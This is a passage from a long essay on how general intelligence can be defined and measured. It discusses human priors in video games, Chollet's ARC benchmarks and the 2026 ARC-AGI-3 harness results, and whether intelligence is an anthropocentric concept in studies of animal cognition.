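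Majumdar rejects "human-level" as a definition because people differ greatly and nobody has settled which tasks to compare them on, or with what resources. "Able to solve any problem" is no better, because some problems, such as determining whether any given program will eventually stop, have no general method of solution. We can leave those out, but then the definition depends entirely on which problems we keep.

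According to Majumdar, a system can also stop counting as general after an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks. How much this matters depends on the kind of change. Suppose a system must succeed at 95% of tasks to count as general, and it succeeds at exactly 95%. If a thousandth of the weight moves from tasks it can do to tasks it can't, it no longer qualifies, even though its average success rate has fallen only from 95% to 94.9%. A slight change to every task matters more, because the system might then fail at all of them. Something like this can happen to people when the pictures in a video game change but the rules stay the same.

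### A video game without its familiar pictures

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much people rely on what they already know. They designed a game in which the player climbs ladders and platforms, avoids spikes and an enemy, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They didn't tell the players the aim. They made several versions of the game, all with the same shortest route, and for each version they recruited 120 people online who hadn't played any of the others.

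| What the researchers changed | Average time in minutes | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Players had to press left and right alternately to climb ladders | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the key, door, enemy and spikes | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| The background looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures replaced the objects, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
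| The background was confusing and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects, with decoy blocks all around them | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects, ladders and platforms were missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, people wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average time rose to about three minutes when the researchers turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys.

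To check whether the new pictures were simply harder to make out, Dubey and colleagues tested a learning program that seeks out situations it can't yet predict. The main game was too difficult for it, so they used a smaller one, in which people needed just under a minute and about 3,000 actions. With the new pictures, people needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions, while the program needed about four million actions with either set of pictures. In further tests, hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the places where one could walk and climb made no significant difference to the program, but it needed almost twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which is built to treat similar-looking things in the same way. So although they describe the program as starting without prior knowledge,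 it had an inductive bias too.

One can take these results as evidence that human skill depends on priors about the human world. People who see a key and a door already know most of what they have to do. Dubey and colleagues found that such knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, a robot could walk up to a princess, but rewards were hidden elsewhere. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

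But the priors that mattered most weren't specific to humans. Replacing familiar objects with plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to the average time, and surrounding those blocks with decoys added another 3.4. Knowing that keys open doors is useful only to someone who lives among people, but expecting distinct objects to be worth investigating, or things that look alike to behave alike, could help almost any animal that can see. People brought mostly knowledge of the physical world to the game, which counts against the fourth step of the argument, at least if one uses human performance to support it.

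One can also conclude that the experiment was too narrow to measure general ability. Each person finished one game once, so nobody could get used to strange pictures and then do better in another game with equally strange ones. In the smaller game, the players needed only about one six-hundredth as many actions as the program, even after the pictures were changed. People also finished the main game with all those visual clues missing, when no learning program of the time could finish any version of it. They still knew about gravity and the arrow keys, so this wasn't a test without priors. Many said that they could win only by memorising the game, but one can memorise what works in any game that stays the same.

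### A universal test that people didn't win

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) designed a test to be fair to both people and machines. They based it on the same theory as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but simplified it so that a person could finish in about twenty minutes. The player moves around a space of three to nine cells with two other characters, Good and Evil, which each repeat a fixed sequence of actions. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. The player can see everything but has to find out which character is which. The characters appear as neutral symbols because a skull, for example, would have identified Evil to people but not to a program.

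There were seven exercises of 20 to 80 steps each, for a total of 350 steps. The score was the average reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a player who moved at random could expect 0. The researchers made sure that no early mistake could trap a player in a place where all later rewards were bad.

Twenty PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department took the test. Their opponent was Q-learning, a simple and popular program that keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step it corrects one entry:

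new estimate = old estimate + 0.05 × (reward + 0.35 × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

The program only learns from the table which actions have led to rewards in situations that looked exactly the same, and it can't reason about where Good will go next.

The people scored 0.237 on average and Q-learning scored 0.259, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With only twenty people, this doesn't show that the two were equally good, but the published statistics suggest that the true human average was between about 0.09 below Q-learning's and 0.05 above it. A large human advantage on this test is therefore unlikely. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, where complexity was measured by how far a standard compression program could shrink the patterns. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

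With no familiar objects to recognise, highly educated people did no better than a table of numbers. This result would be expected if human skill rests on priors. It also fits LeCun's claim that humans seem general only because they usually deal with problems that suit them.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude instead that their test probably wasn't general enough. They say that Q-learning isn't very intelligent and that the scores don't reflect the real difference between it and humans. This reasoning risks being circular. If researchers reject any universal test on which people fail to beat a simple program, they are using human performance as the standard for the test, and the fourth step correctly describes how they use the word "intelligent".

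They have other reasons for doubt, however. Good and Evil never reacted to what the player did, and the seven exercises were all versions of the same small game. One could reject so narrow a test without having an opinion about who ought to win. The researchers had also tuned Q-learning for the game. They chose the two numbers in its formula, 0.05 and 0.35, after trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each, with episodes of 10,000 steps, which amounts to at least four billion steps of practice in similar spaces. Only these two well-chosen numbers carried over to the test, but the people had no comparable preparation.

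General intelligence is the capacity to become competent in many domains, and neither experiment moved its learners from one domain to another. Q-learning began every exercise with a fresh table. To use it for chess or arithmetic, a programmer would have to decide what counts as a situation, an action and a reward, whereas the people who took the test could have started on either after a short explanation. A better test would give the same learner a series of unfamiliar games with different rules, forbid its designers from adjusting it along the way, and measure how much practice it needed for each game.

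## Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

A learner that needs little practice with an unfamiliar game may be good at learning, or its designers may have given it the right knowledge beforehand. To account for this, Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposes defining a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from training to new situations. By "priors" he means any useful information a system has before it starts to practise, whether or not it can be expressed as probabilities. He therefore accepts that every learner depends on bias and tries to allow for it in the score.

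Chollet chose his definition because skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but Deep Blue got its knowledge of the game from its programmers. Large amounts of data can also give a machine skill without making it good at learning. Chollet imagines a program with a table of situations from a video game and a good move for each. In a new situation, the program plays the move listed for the most similar one. With enough entries, it would play the game very well but be no better at learning another. He also gives a real example, OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

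### The formula and a worked case

For each task, Chollet's formula is roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope. The value says how much the person using the formula cares about the task. Chollet also weights by the probability of each course of training that leads to the required skill, so a system that gets there only some of the time scores lower.

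Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty as shares of the Kolmogorov complexity of the solution, which is the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share that the untrained system already contains. Experience is the share that training supplies, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that fits the training examples.

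Suppose two programs learn a new board game, and both win 60% of their games after the same training. The solution is 1,000 bits long. Program A started with 600 bits of the solution, in a library of routines for similar games, and program B started with 100. Training gave each 300 relevant bits, and the simplest program that fits the training examples contains 200 of those.

| | Program A | Program B |
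|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Difficulty / (priors + experience) | 0.22 | 1.75 |

(Neither program has all 1,000 bits, but the program each ends up with doesn't have to be the shortest one.) B scores almost eight times as high for the same skill. A's library lowers its score in two ways, because it adds to the priors and leaves less to generalise. A program that contained the whole solution from the start would score zero.

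Oddly, if the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works on the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero and no learner gets any credit. A system that is given 2, 4, 6, 8 and answers 10 would get no credit, although Legg and Hutter use this question to show what IQ tests reward. Chollet defends this by arguing that the simplest account of the past throws away information that may matter later. In his example, a learner is given the label "false" for the point −0.75 and "true" for 0.15, and must label −0.1. The simple rule "true if above zero" gives "false". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gives "true", which Chollet stipulates is correct. But if he had stipulated the opposite, the simple rule would have been right. The example shows that the simplest rule can fail, which the no-free-lunch theorems already imply, but not that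 it usually does.

The formula also inherits the problem of the reference machine, because the choice of programming language sets the baseline from which it measures a system's knowledge. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, supposes that a task's generalisation difficulty is 1/100 in one language. In another language, where every complexity is a million bits greater, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. That change wouldn't reverse the ranking of the two board-game programs, but B's score would be only a little over twice A's. Switching to a language with a single command that does what A's library does would matter more, because the solution would no longer have to spell out those 600 bits and the library would almost cease to count as a prior.

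### The 2017 argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Two years before he published this definition, Chollet argued that intelligence is always situational. In that essay, which MIRI quotes in its reply, he described a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He asked whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to use its eight limbs, or survive more than a few days. Human brains come with built-in expectations of hands that grab and a mouth that sucks. He also wrote that children who grow up in the wild can't acquire language when they return to society. He concluded that nobody could make an agent arbitrarily intelligent by improving its brain alone.

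Yudkowsky's reply distinguishes a bias that slows learning from one that prevents it. He says the part of the brain that controls movement may resemble either of two learners predicting coin tosses. The first always gives heads a 73% chance, whatever it sees. The second uses Laplace's rule but starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, which also gives 73%. If the coin actually lands heads 7% of the time, then after 1,000 tosses with 70 heads the second learner puts the chance of heads at 143/1,100, or 13%. After 10,000 tosses at the same rate, its estimate is below 8%. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know which learner the brain resembles, but he expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot, since they learn to fly aeroplanes. He also says that the need for some experience doesn't show that a lot is needed.

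Yudkowsky's main point is that a general intelligence has to cope with only one world, which is highly structured. People can walk on the Moon, although nobody evolved there, because learning from the past works on the Moon as it does on Earth. They would be helpless in a universe where an electron's charge today had nothing to do with its charge yesterday, but no AI will have to work in such a universe either. Yudkowsky argues that, relative to our world, some learners are clearly more general than others. Laplace's rule can learn any fixed frequency of heads, which the 73% learner can't. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule learns only that a third of the tosses are heads. Solomonoff's method would find every pattern that a short enough program can generate.

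This reply answers Chollet's argument from the no-free-lunch theorem. It is consistent with the third step of the argument about intelligence, because it ranks intelligence relative to a domain, but it contradicts the fourth, because that domain is the physical world. It deals less fully with Chollet's point about culture, which is that people reached the Moon with rockets and suits that no single brain could have invented. Yudkowsky responds that chimpanzees also belong to a broader system, and this didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter than they are.

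### Why the scope is human

By 2019 Chollet no longer treated the theorem as settling the matter. He noted that it averages uniformly over all problems, although problems in our universe aren't uniformly distributed, and asked how far human intelligence extends. He compared the mind to the human body, which evolved to run on the savanna but can also swim the Channel and climb Everest. The body still can't survive on Venus or in most of the rest of the universe. He argued that the mind, likewise, can go far beyond the tasks that shaped it but remains highly specialised.

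Chollet's best evidence is the puzzle of finding the shortest route through a set of points on a map. People quickly find nearly perfect routes when there are few points. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a trivial method that always goes to the farthest point. The two tasks look equally orderly, but only finding the shortest route resembles finding one's way home. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

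Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence needs a scope, and that for now it should be the tasks that matter to humans. He writes, against Legg and Hutter, that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary". His reasons don't all support so strong a statement. The need for a scope is conceptual, but any scope would meet it. He argues for a human scope on practical grounds, because he thinks researchers can't yet assess any other. He allows that an intelligence very different from ours could exist and have value.

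Chollet makes one claim about how people use the word "intelligence" that bears directly on the fourth step. He says we wouldn't perceive a system as intelligent if its tasks had nothing in common with ours. He points out that markets and biological evolution adapt and reach goals in many settings, and says we don't class them as intelligent because they aren't enough like us. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. For example, evolution takes thousands of generations to find what an engineer might find in an afternoon, and by Chollet's own definition such a slow learner isn't very intelligent.

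### Core knowledge and a puzzle

To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet wanted a test that requires only what people know at birth. He took the list from a theory in developmental psychology called core knowledge, which attributes four sets of expectations to infants:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect one another only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which pursue goals and do so efficiently.
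- One can compare, add and subtract small numbers of things.
- Things have distances and directions, and can be inside or outside one another.

Chollet holds that other primates largely share these expectations. Genes come to encode only what stays true for a very long time, so evolution has had little chance to give humans much innate knowledge that other primates lack. The list is therefore less specific to humans than the scope is, and an animal that had never met a person could use all of it.

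The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles, most of them handmade. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid, getting every cell right within three attempts. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things. Here is a small puzzle in the same style, with R for a red cell, B for a blue one and a dot for an empty one.

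```
Example 1
R . . . B         . . . R B
R . . . B   -->   . . . R B
. . . . B         . . . . B

Example 2
B B B B           B B B B
. . . .           . R R .
. . . .     -->   . . . .
. R R .           . . . .

Test
B . . . .
B . . R R   -->   ?
B . . . R
```

Most people will say that the red shape slides until it touches the blue wall. In the test, the shape moves two cells to the left, so the lower red cell ends up in the third column with a gap between it and the wall. This answer relies on the expectation that neighbouring red cells form one object, which keeps its shape and stops on contact, and on geometry for the direction of movement. Some people may also think of the red shape as trying to reach the wall, which draws on knowledge about agents. The puzzle doesn't need numbers, but others in ARC do, such as those where the solver has to find the shape that appears most often.

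The rule that each red cell slides separately fits both examples equally well. Under that rule, the lower cell slides to the wall and ends up in the second column. A learner that treats every cell as a separate object would choose this rule, and ARC would mark its answer wrong. The correct answer therefore depends on an inductive bias that the test-taker has to share with the person who made the puzzle.

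### The scores in 2026

When Chollet published ARC, he wrote that no existing machine learning technique could make meaningful progress on it. By January 2025, he was explaining why it meant little that systems had solved it. He called this first version, ARC-AGI-1, the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. In the same remark, which Simon Willison reposted on his weblog, he said that passing the test shows that a system has some of this ability but not how much. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, followed it with ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same type, and in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3.

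ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the aim is and how to achieve it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so the benchmark comes closer than earlier versions to measuring how efficiently a player acquires a skill. To set the baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. It says that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

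Earlier in 2026, the leading models could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did far better, but its score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game's state to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

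| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says that by this measure Astra has surpassed human efficiency, but it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Some reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol used the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

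### Whether a harness is a prior

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had already tried both changes on GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the official harness at the time discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

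Under Chollet's formula, letting a model retain its reasoning between moves doesn't give it prior knowledge of the games. If a model infers that a yellow switch opens a gate and uses that fact ten moves later, the fact counts as experience because it came from playing. Human testers also remembered their thoughts between moves. A person who forgot every plan after each action would do badly too, and most of us would blame the forgetting rather than the person's intelligence.

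But a system learns partly by retaining and condensing what it has learned. With the Adapter, software outside the model does some of this, and OpenAI trained its models to work with such software. The two percentages are therefore scores for two different systems, the model with notes and the model with a fuller memory. ARC Prize reports both. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and it believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness.

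Other harnesses can supply more than memory. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built a maze solver and a program to predict patrols' movements. It wrote these tools during play, so they weren't priors, but the human testers had no way to build such tools. If the harness had come with the maze solver, the solver would have been a prior for mazes. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on the official test. The scores alone don't show how much of the difference comes from memory and how much from useful knowledge. Finding out would require examining the harness and preferably testing it on games invented afterwards by someone who hadn't seen it.

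A more serious difficulty is that the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't account for the priors a model brings to the test. A company could write thousands of games like the public ones and train a model on them. Keeping the test games secret would prevent the model from memorising answers, but not from practising that type of game. Chollet's formula would count this practice against the model, but the ARC-AGI-3 score wouldn't, because it is based only on actions during the test.

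### Can anyone measure the priors?

Chollet admits that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with sufficiently similar priors, and says that nobody should use a test like ARC on a system with more extensive priors than the test assumes. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing surely has more extensive priors. By this standard, Astra's impressive results show what it can do in unfamiliar games, but not whether it is more or less intelligent than a person.

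The obstacle is theoretical as well as practical. Gurevich notes that no program can even approximate the complexities in the formula to within a fixed error. Experiments can give partial answers. Researchers can remove one cue at a time and measure how much worse the learner does, as Dubey and colleagues did with their video game. They can also start a network from random weights many times and record which rules it favours, as Mingard and colleagues did. The first method shows which priors matter for one task, but not how many bits they contain. The second needs a system that researchers can restart at will, so it wouldn't work on a person, an octopus or a model whose owner keeps it private.

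It is also uncertain what an ARC score predicts. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared language models' results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with users' preferences between models and with practical tasks such as extracting names from text. Models that did better on ARC often did no better on these other measures. They suggest evaluating models by how well they do across many tasks instead of by intelligence. Chollet could reply that many practical tasks reward stored knowledge, which ARC is designed not to test. But he also wrote that a good test should predict performance outside the test, and listed this among the things ARC had yet to establish. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally that an excellent result on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broad abilities.

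### Which biases the definition keeps

Even a perfect measurement of priors wouldn't take bias out of the definition. Chollet wants to control for knowledge about the world, such as the idea of an object, but not for assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that the world has a modular structure, because he says that these assumptions are intelligence. He concedes that the boundary is subjective. The brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions, for example, could be knowledge about space or a way of learning about places. We should deduct it as a head start if we call it knowledge, but not if we call it a way of learning, because then it is part of what we wanted to measure. The formula avoids this choice by counting as a prior everything in the untrained system that helps to specify the solution. That includes the learning procedure, so the formula deducts some of what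 Chollet calls intelligence.

A system with no priors at all could not get a high score either, since it would reach the required skill only by luck. The best learner has a small amount of bias that helps with many tasks. Suppose it takes 50 bits to state that shapes move as wholes. In a puzzle with a 1,000-bit solution, this adds at most 0.05 to the priors, and it may save a lot of practice across hundreds of puzzles. If the cells in every puzzle in the scope moved separately, the same 50 bits would lead to wrong answers, and some other learner would score highest.

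The definition therefore penalises knowledge of particular tasks while still favouring a bias that suits the scope as a whole, as it must according to the third step of the argument. The fourth step applies only to the values that the user assigns to tasks. Chollet calls these values subjective and suggests giving no value to tasks irrelevant to human experience. A marine biologist could instead give high values to opening shells and hiding from sharks, and the same formula would produce a different ranking.

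## Animal intelligence and the charge of anthropomorphism

Psychologists compared animals with people long before anyone did the same with machines. Harlow and Settlage (1934), in *Comparative behavior of primates*, laid out strings in various patterns in front of 31 monkeys, who had to pull the one string in each pattern that had a piece of apple on it. They did about as well as three-year-old children. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* objects that this makes human intelligence the measure of animal minds. Researchers do this openly when they compare an animal with a child, and less openly when they choose tasks that suit human strengths.

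Some writers hold that "intelligent" means little more than "like us". This is a stronger claim than the fourth step of the argument, that speakers have in mind the problems that matter to humans, because a machine could solve all those problems in ways no human would recognise.

### A label for human success

*What is intelligent life?*, an Aeon magazine essay by the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, calls intelligence a "hominin-shaped heuristic". (Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.) They mean that it's a quick way to spot people with useful abilities, and that these abilities are a jumble our ancestors acquired at very different times. Tool use probably goes back to our common ancestor with chimpanzees, about seven million years ago, while speech began sometime between two million and 500,000 years ago.

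In living people, abilities such as language, planning, tool use, counting and recognising oneself in a mirror occur together, so one is good evidence of the others. Someone who speaks in complicated sentences can almost certainly plan dinner. Desmond and Haslam say this is because language is a sign that the speaker is human, and humans are good at planning. The inference isn't safe for other species. A sea otter that uses tools may not be able to count or recognise itself in a mirror.

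Desmond and Haslam also explain why people care so much about intelligence. Our ancestors were no match for a leopard, but those who noticed how their neighbours had survived one could copy them. They think this made us alert to unexpected success, and that we call something intelligent when it does better than we expected. *Portia* spiders, for example, can plan a roundabout route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight, which impresses people who expected less of a spider. The impression fades once we can explain the behaviour, just as chess stopped counting as a mark of intelligence after computers beat grandmasters. They conclude that intelligence is "primarily a synonym for humanness".

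Surprise may explain when people call something intelligent, but not what they mean by it. A chess champion's tenth title surprises nobody, yet we don't think she has become less intelligent since her first. Desmond and Haslam themselves write that discovering the spiders' planning didn't change what the spiders had been doing all along. If so, people who expected nothing of the spiders had underestimated them, which means the spiders already had some intelligence to underestimate.

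Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow, which appears only to someone standing at the right angle to the sun and the raindrops. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows the limits of their conclusion. A camera in the same spot would record the rainbow too, so something can depend on a point of view without that point of view being human.

*Intelligence in animals, humans and machines* (Holm and Banerjee, 2024), a short opinion column, starts from Chollet's point that comparing intelligence requires a choice of tasks. Dogs, for instance, are much better than people at processing smells and sounds. Holm and Banerjee say we rank ourselves above other animals because we chose the tasks we care about. They call for a change of outlook like the one that followed the discovery that the Earth orbits the Sun.

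This appeal makes sense only if a notion of intelligence that isn't centred on humans is possible, which Desmond and Haslam seem to deny. Holm and Banerjee also remark that humans have "conquered the world", although by many definitions we aren't smarter than animals. Whatever ability made this conquest possible has mattered a great deal to other species, so an interest in it isn't peculiar to us.

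### Three claims in one complaint

People who complain that intelligence is an anthropocentric idea may mean that our tests favour humans, or that we learned the word from human examples. They may also mean that the property itself is relative to humans, so that an octopus is intelligent only to the degree that it resembles us. These claims are independent and need different evidence.

A better test should give a different result from a biased one. But if intelligence were relative to humans, a better test could only measure more accurately how humanlike an animal is.

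*Why intelligence isn't a thing* points out that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. Normal people do both, so one word has been enough. In AI, learning and doing are usually separate, because developers train a system before they deploy it, and the essay attributes the resulting confusion to "ingrained anthropomorphism". This is good evidence that human examples shaped the word "intelligent".

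But a word's meaning need not stay tied to the examples from which people learned it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In everyday speech, "fish" once meant roughly any animal that lives in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept that excludes those two, because it was more useful to science. We don't conclude from this history that whether an animal is a fish depends on the people who first used the word.

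### What happened when researchers changed the tests

Gibbons, small apes that swing from branch to branch, did badly in early string-pulling experiments, in which the ropes lay on a flat surface. *Gibbon strategies in a food competition task* (Sánchez-Amaro, Ball and Rossano, 2021) reports that when the researcher Benjamin Beck raised the ropes so that gibbons could grasp them, the animals took part more and performed better. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* describes a stick and a banana instead of ropes but gives the same explanation, that a gibbon's hooklike hands are excellent for swinging through trees but very poor at the handling the original task required.

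The gibbon result supports the claim that tests can be biased, but it counts against the claim that intelligence is relative to humans. Raising the ropes left the gibbons' hands, and presumably their minds, as unlike ours as before. If the new test measured them more accurately, the old one had missed an ability they already had.

One could object that humans chose string-pulling as the task, so Beck only found another way in which gibbons resemble us. But we can describe the ability without mentioning humans, as getting food by moving something connected to it. That could help any animal that pulls a branch to bring fruit within reach. Studying gibbons can't settle whether this ability is part of intelligence, or how much it should count, because that depends partly on how we define "intelligence".

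A test can also be biased in favour of some animals over others. The original string test, in which food hangs below a perch, favours perching birds that can pull up a string with the beak and hold it down with a foot. Ring-billed gulls have webbed feet and probably couldn't do this, so *Waterbird solves the string-pull test* removed the bias by putting the food in a transparent box, ten centimetres behind a slit, with the string lying flat and sticking out through the slit.

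Wakonig, Auersperg and O'Hara (2021), in *String-pulling in the Goffin's cockatoo (Cacatua goffiniana)*, gave the hanging version of the task to 12 cockatoos, and seven got the food on their first attempt. The paper also describes an experiment by Irene Pepperberg with four grey parrots, two of which had learned to use words. Those two didn't pull the string but asked the experimenter for the food. If only pulls counted, they would have failed because they behaved more like people, since asking for help is a very human way to solve a problem.

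Success at a task also doesn't show that an animal thinks as we do. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks* lists several ways an animal might succeed at pulling a string to get food. It may understand that pulling the string will bring the food, simply go for the nearest food, or keep pulling because it sees the food approach. New Caledonian crows with no experience of strings couldn't solve a version with a broken string when their view of the approaching food was restricted, which suggests that they rely on seeing it move.

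Some failures are not the test's fault. In *Cognitive Flexibility in Gibbons (Hylobatidae)*, Cunningham (2006) gave gibbons a rake to pull in food. They did well when the rake was already in line with the food, and with practice they learned to steer the food around a trap, but they did poorly when they had to position the rake themselves. In another task, none of them learned to dip a stick into a box of liquid food. Cunningham adds that the gibbons showed little interest in these harder tasks, so their failure may not reflect a limit on what they can understand.

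Some changes to a test make it fairer, while others make it easier. Raising a rope helps a gibbon grip it, but the gibbon must still work out what will happen if it pulls. Lining up the rake with the food solves part of the problem for the animal. If researchers kept adding help of this second kind until the animal succeeded, they would be measuring their own ingenuity instead of the animal's intelligence.

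Much also remains untested. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues cite a review of 574 studies of primate cognition published between 2014 and 2019, only two of which included gibbons. A low opinion of an animal's intelligence may therefore rest on very little evidence.

### Whether the abilities go together

Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird of the crow family, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in thousands of places each autumn and relies largely on memory to find them months later. Few people could do this without a map, yet many would call it good memory rather than intelligence. Nutcrackers would rank higher in intelligence if memory for places counted for more.

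How much such choices matter can be seen from three imaginary animals with marks out of ten.

| | Remembering places | Using tools | Average, equal weights | Average, 60% weight on memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Animal B | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Animal C | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The choice of weights affects only some of the comparisons. A ranks above B when memory gets more than about 55% of the weight, but C ranks last under any weights because A and B both beat it at both tasks.

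The weight given to each task would hardly matter if animals that were good at one task were usually good at the rest. *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?* (Poirier et al., 2020) is a meta-analysis of 555 correlations between scores on different tasks, each measured within a single species. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). If the scores follow bell curves, then in about 56 of 100 random pairs of animals, the one that does better on one task also does better on the other. Chance would give 50, and the figure for people taking the two halves of the SAT is about 75.

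The true correlation may be higher than the measured 0.185. An animal that is tired or frightened one day may do much better the next, and such noise lowers the measured correlation. If repeating any of the tests gave scores that correlated at only 0.5 with the first set, a measured correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true one of 0.185/0.5 = 0.37. The measured correlation also describes differences between individuals, so it doesn't show whether a species that is good at one task tends to be good at others.

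Even so, the result favours Desmond and Haslam's description of intelligence as a jumble of traits, and it is a reason not to infer from an otter's tool use that it can count. It does not support their further claim that intelligence is a synonym for humanness. Abilities that barely correlate can still be real, and nutcrackers would find their seeds even if humans had never existed.

Many scientists who study behaviour avoid the problem of weights. HeraldNet's *Chimps can do something that AI can't* reports that they break intelligence down into measurable abilities and leave others to argue about whether cats are smarter than dogs.

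### Many goals and no single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. They argue that reducing intelligence to a single number requires arbitrary choices. One model might give a system a score of 3.56, but an equally plausible model that weighs the tasks differently would give a very different score.

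Chilson and Schwitzgebel use a separate term, familiar intelligence, for intelligence that resembles our own. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses in most respects, and AI is the strangest intelligence we have met so far. For example, changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments showing that classifiers respond consistently to real features of such pictures that people can't see. They compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

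The idea that "intelligent" means "like us" is much less appealing once familiarity is separated from intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask who "we" are supposed to be. To someone from a rich industrial country, a hunter-gatherer's intelligence is less familiar than a neighbour's. If intelligence were resemblance to the speaker, whether the hunter-gatherer or the neighbour was more intelligent would depend on which of them was speaking, and hardly anyone uses the word that way.

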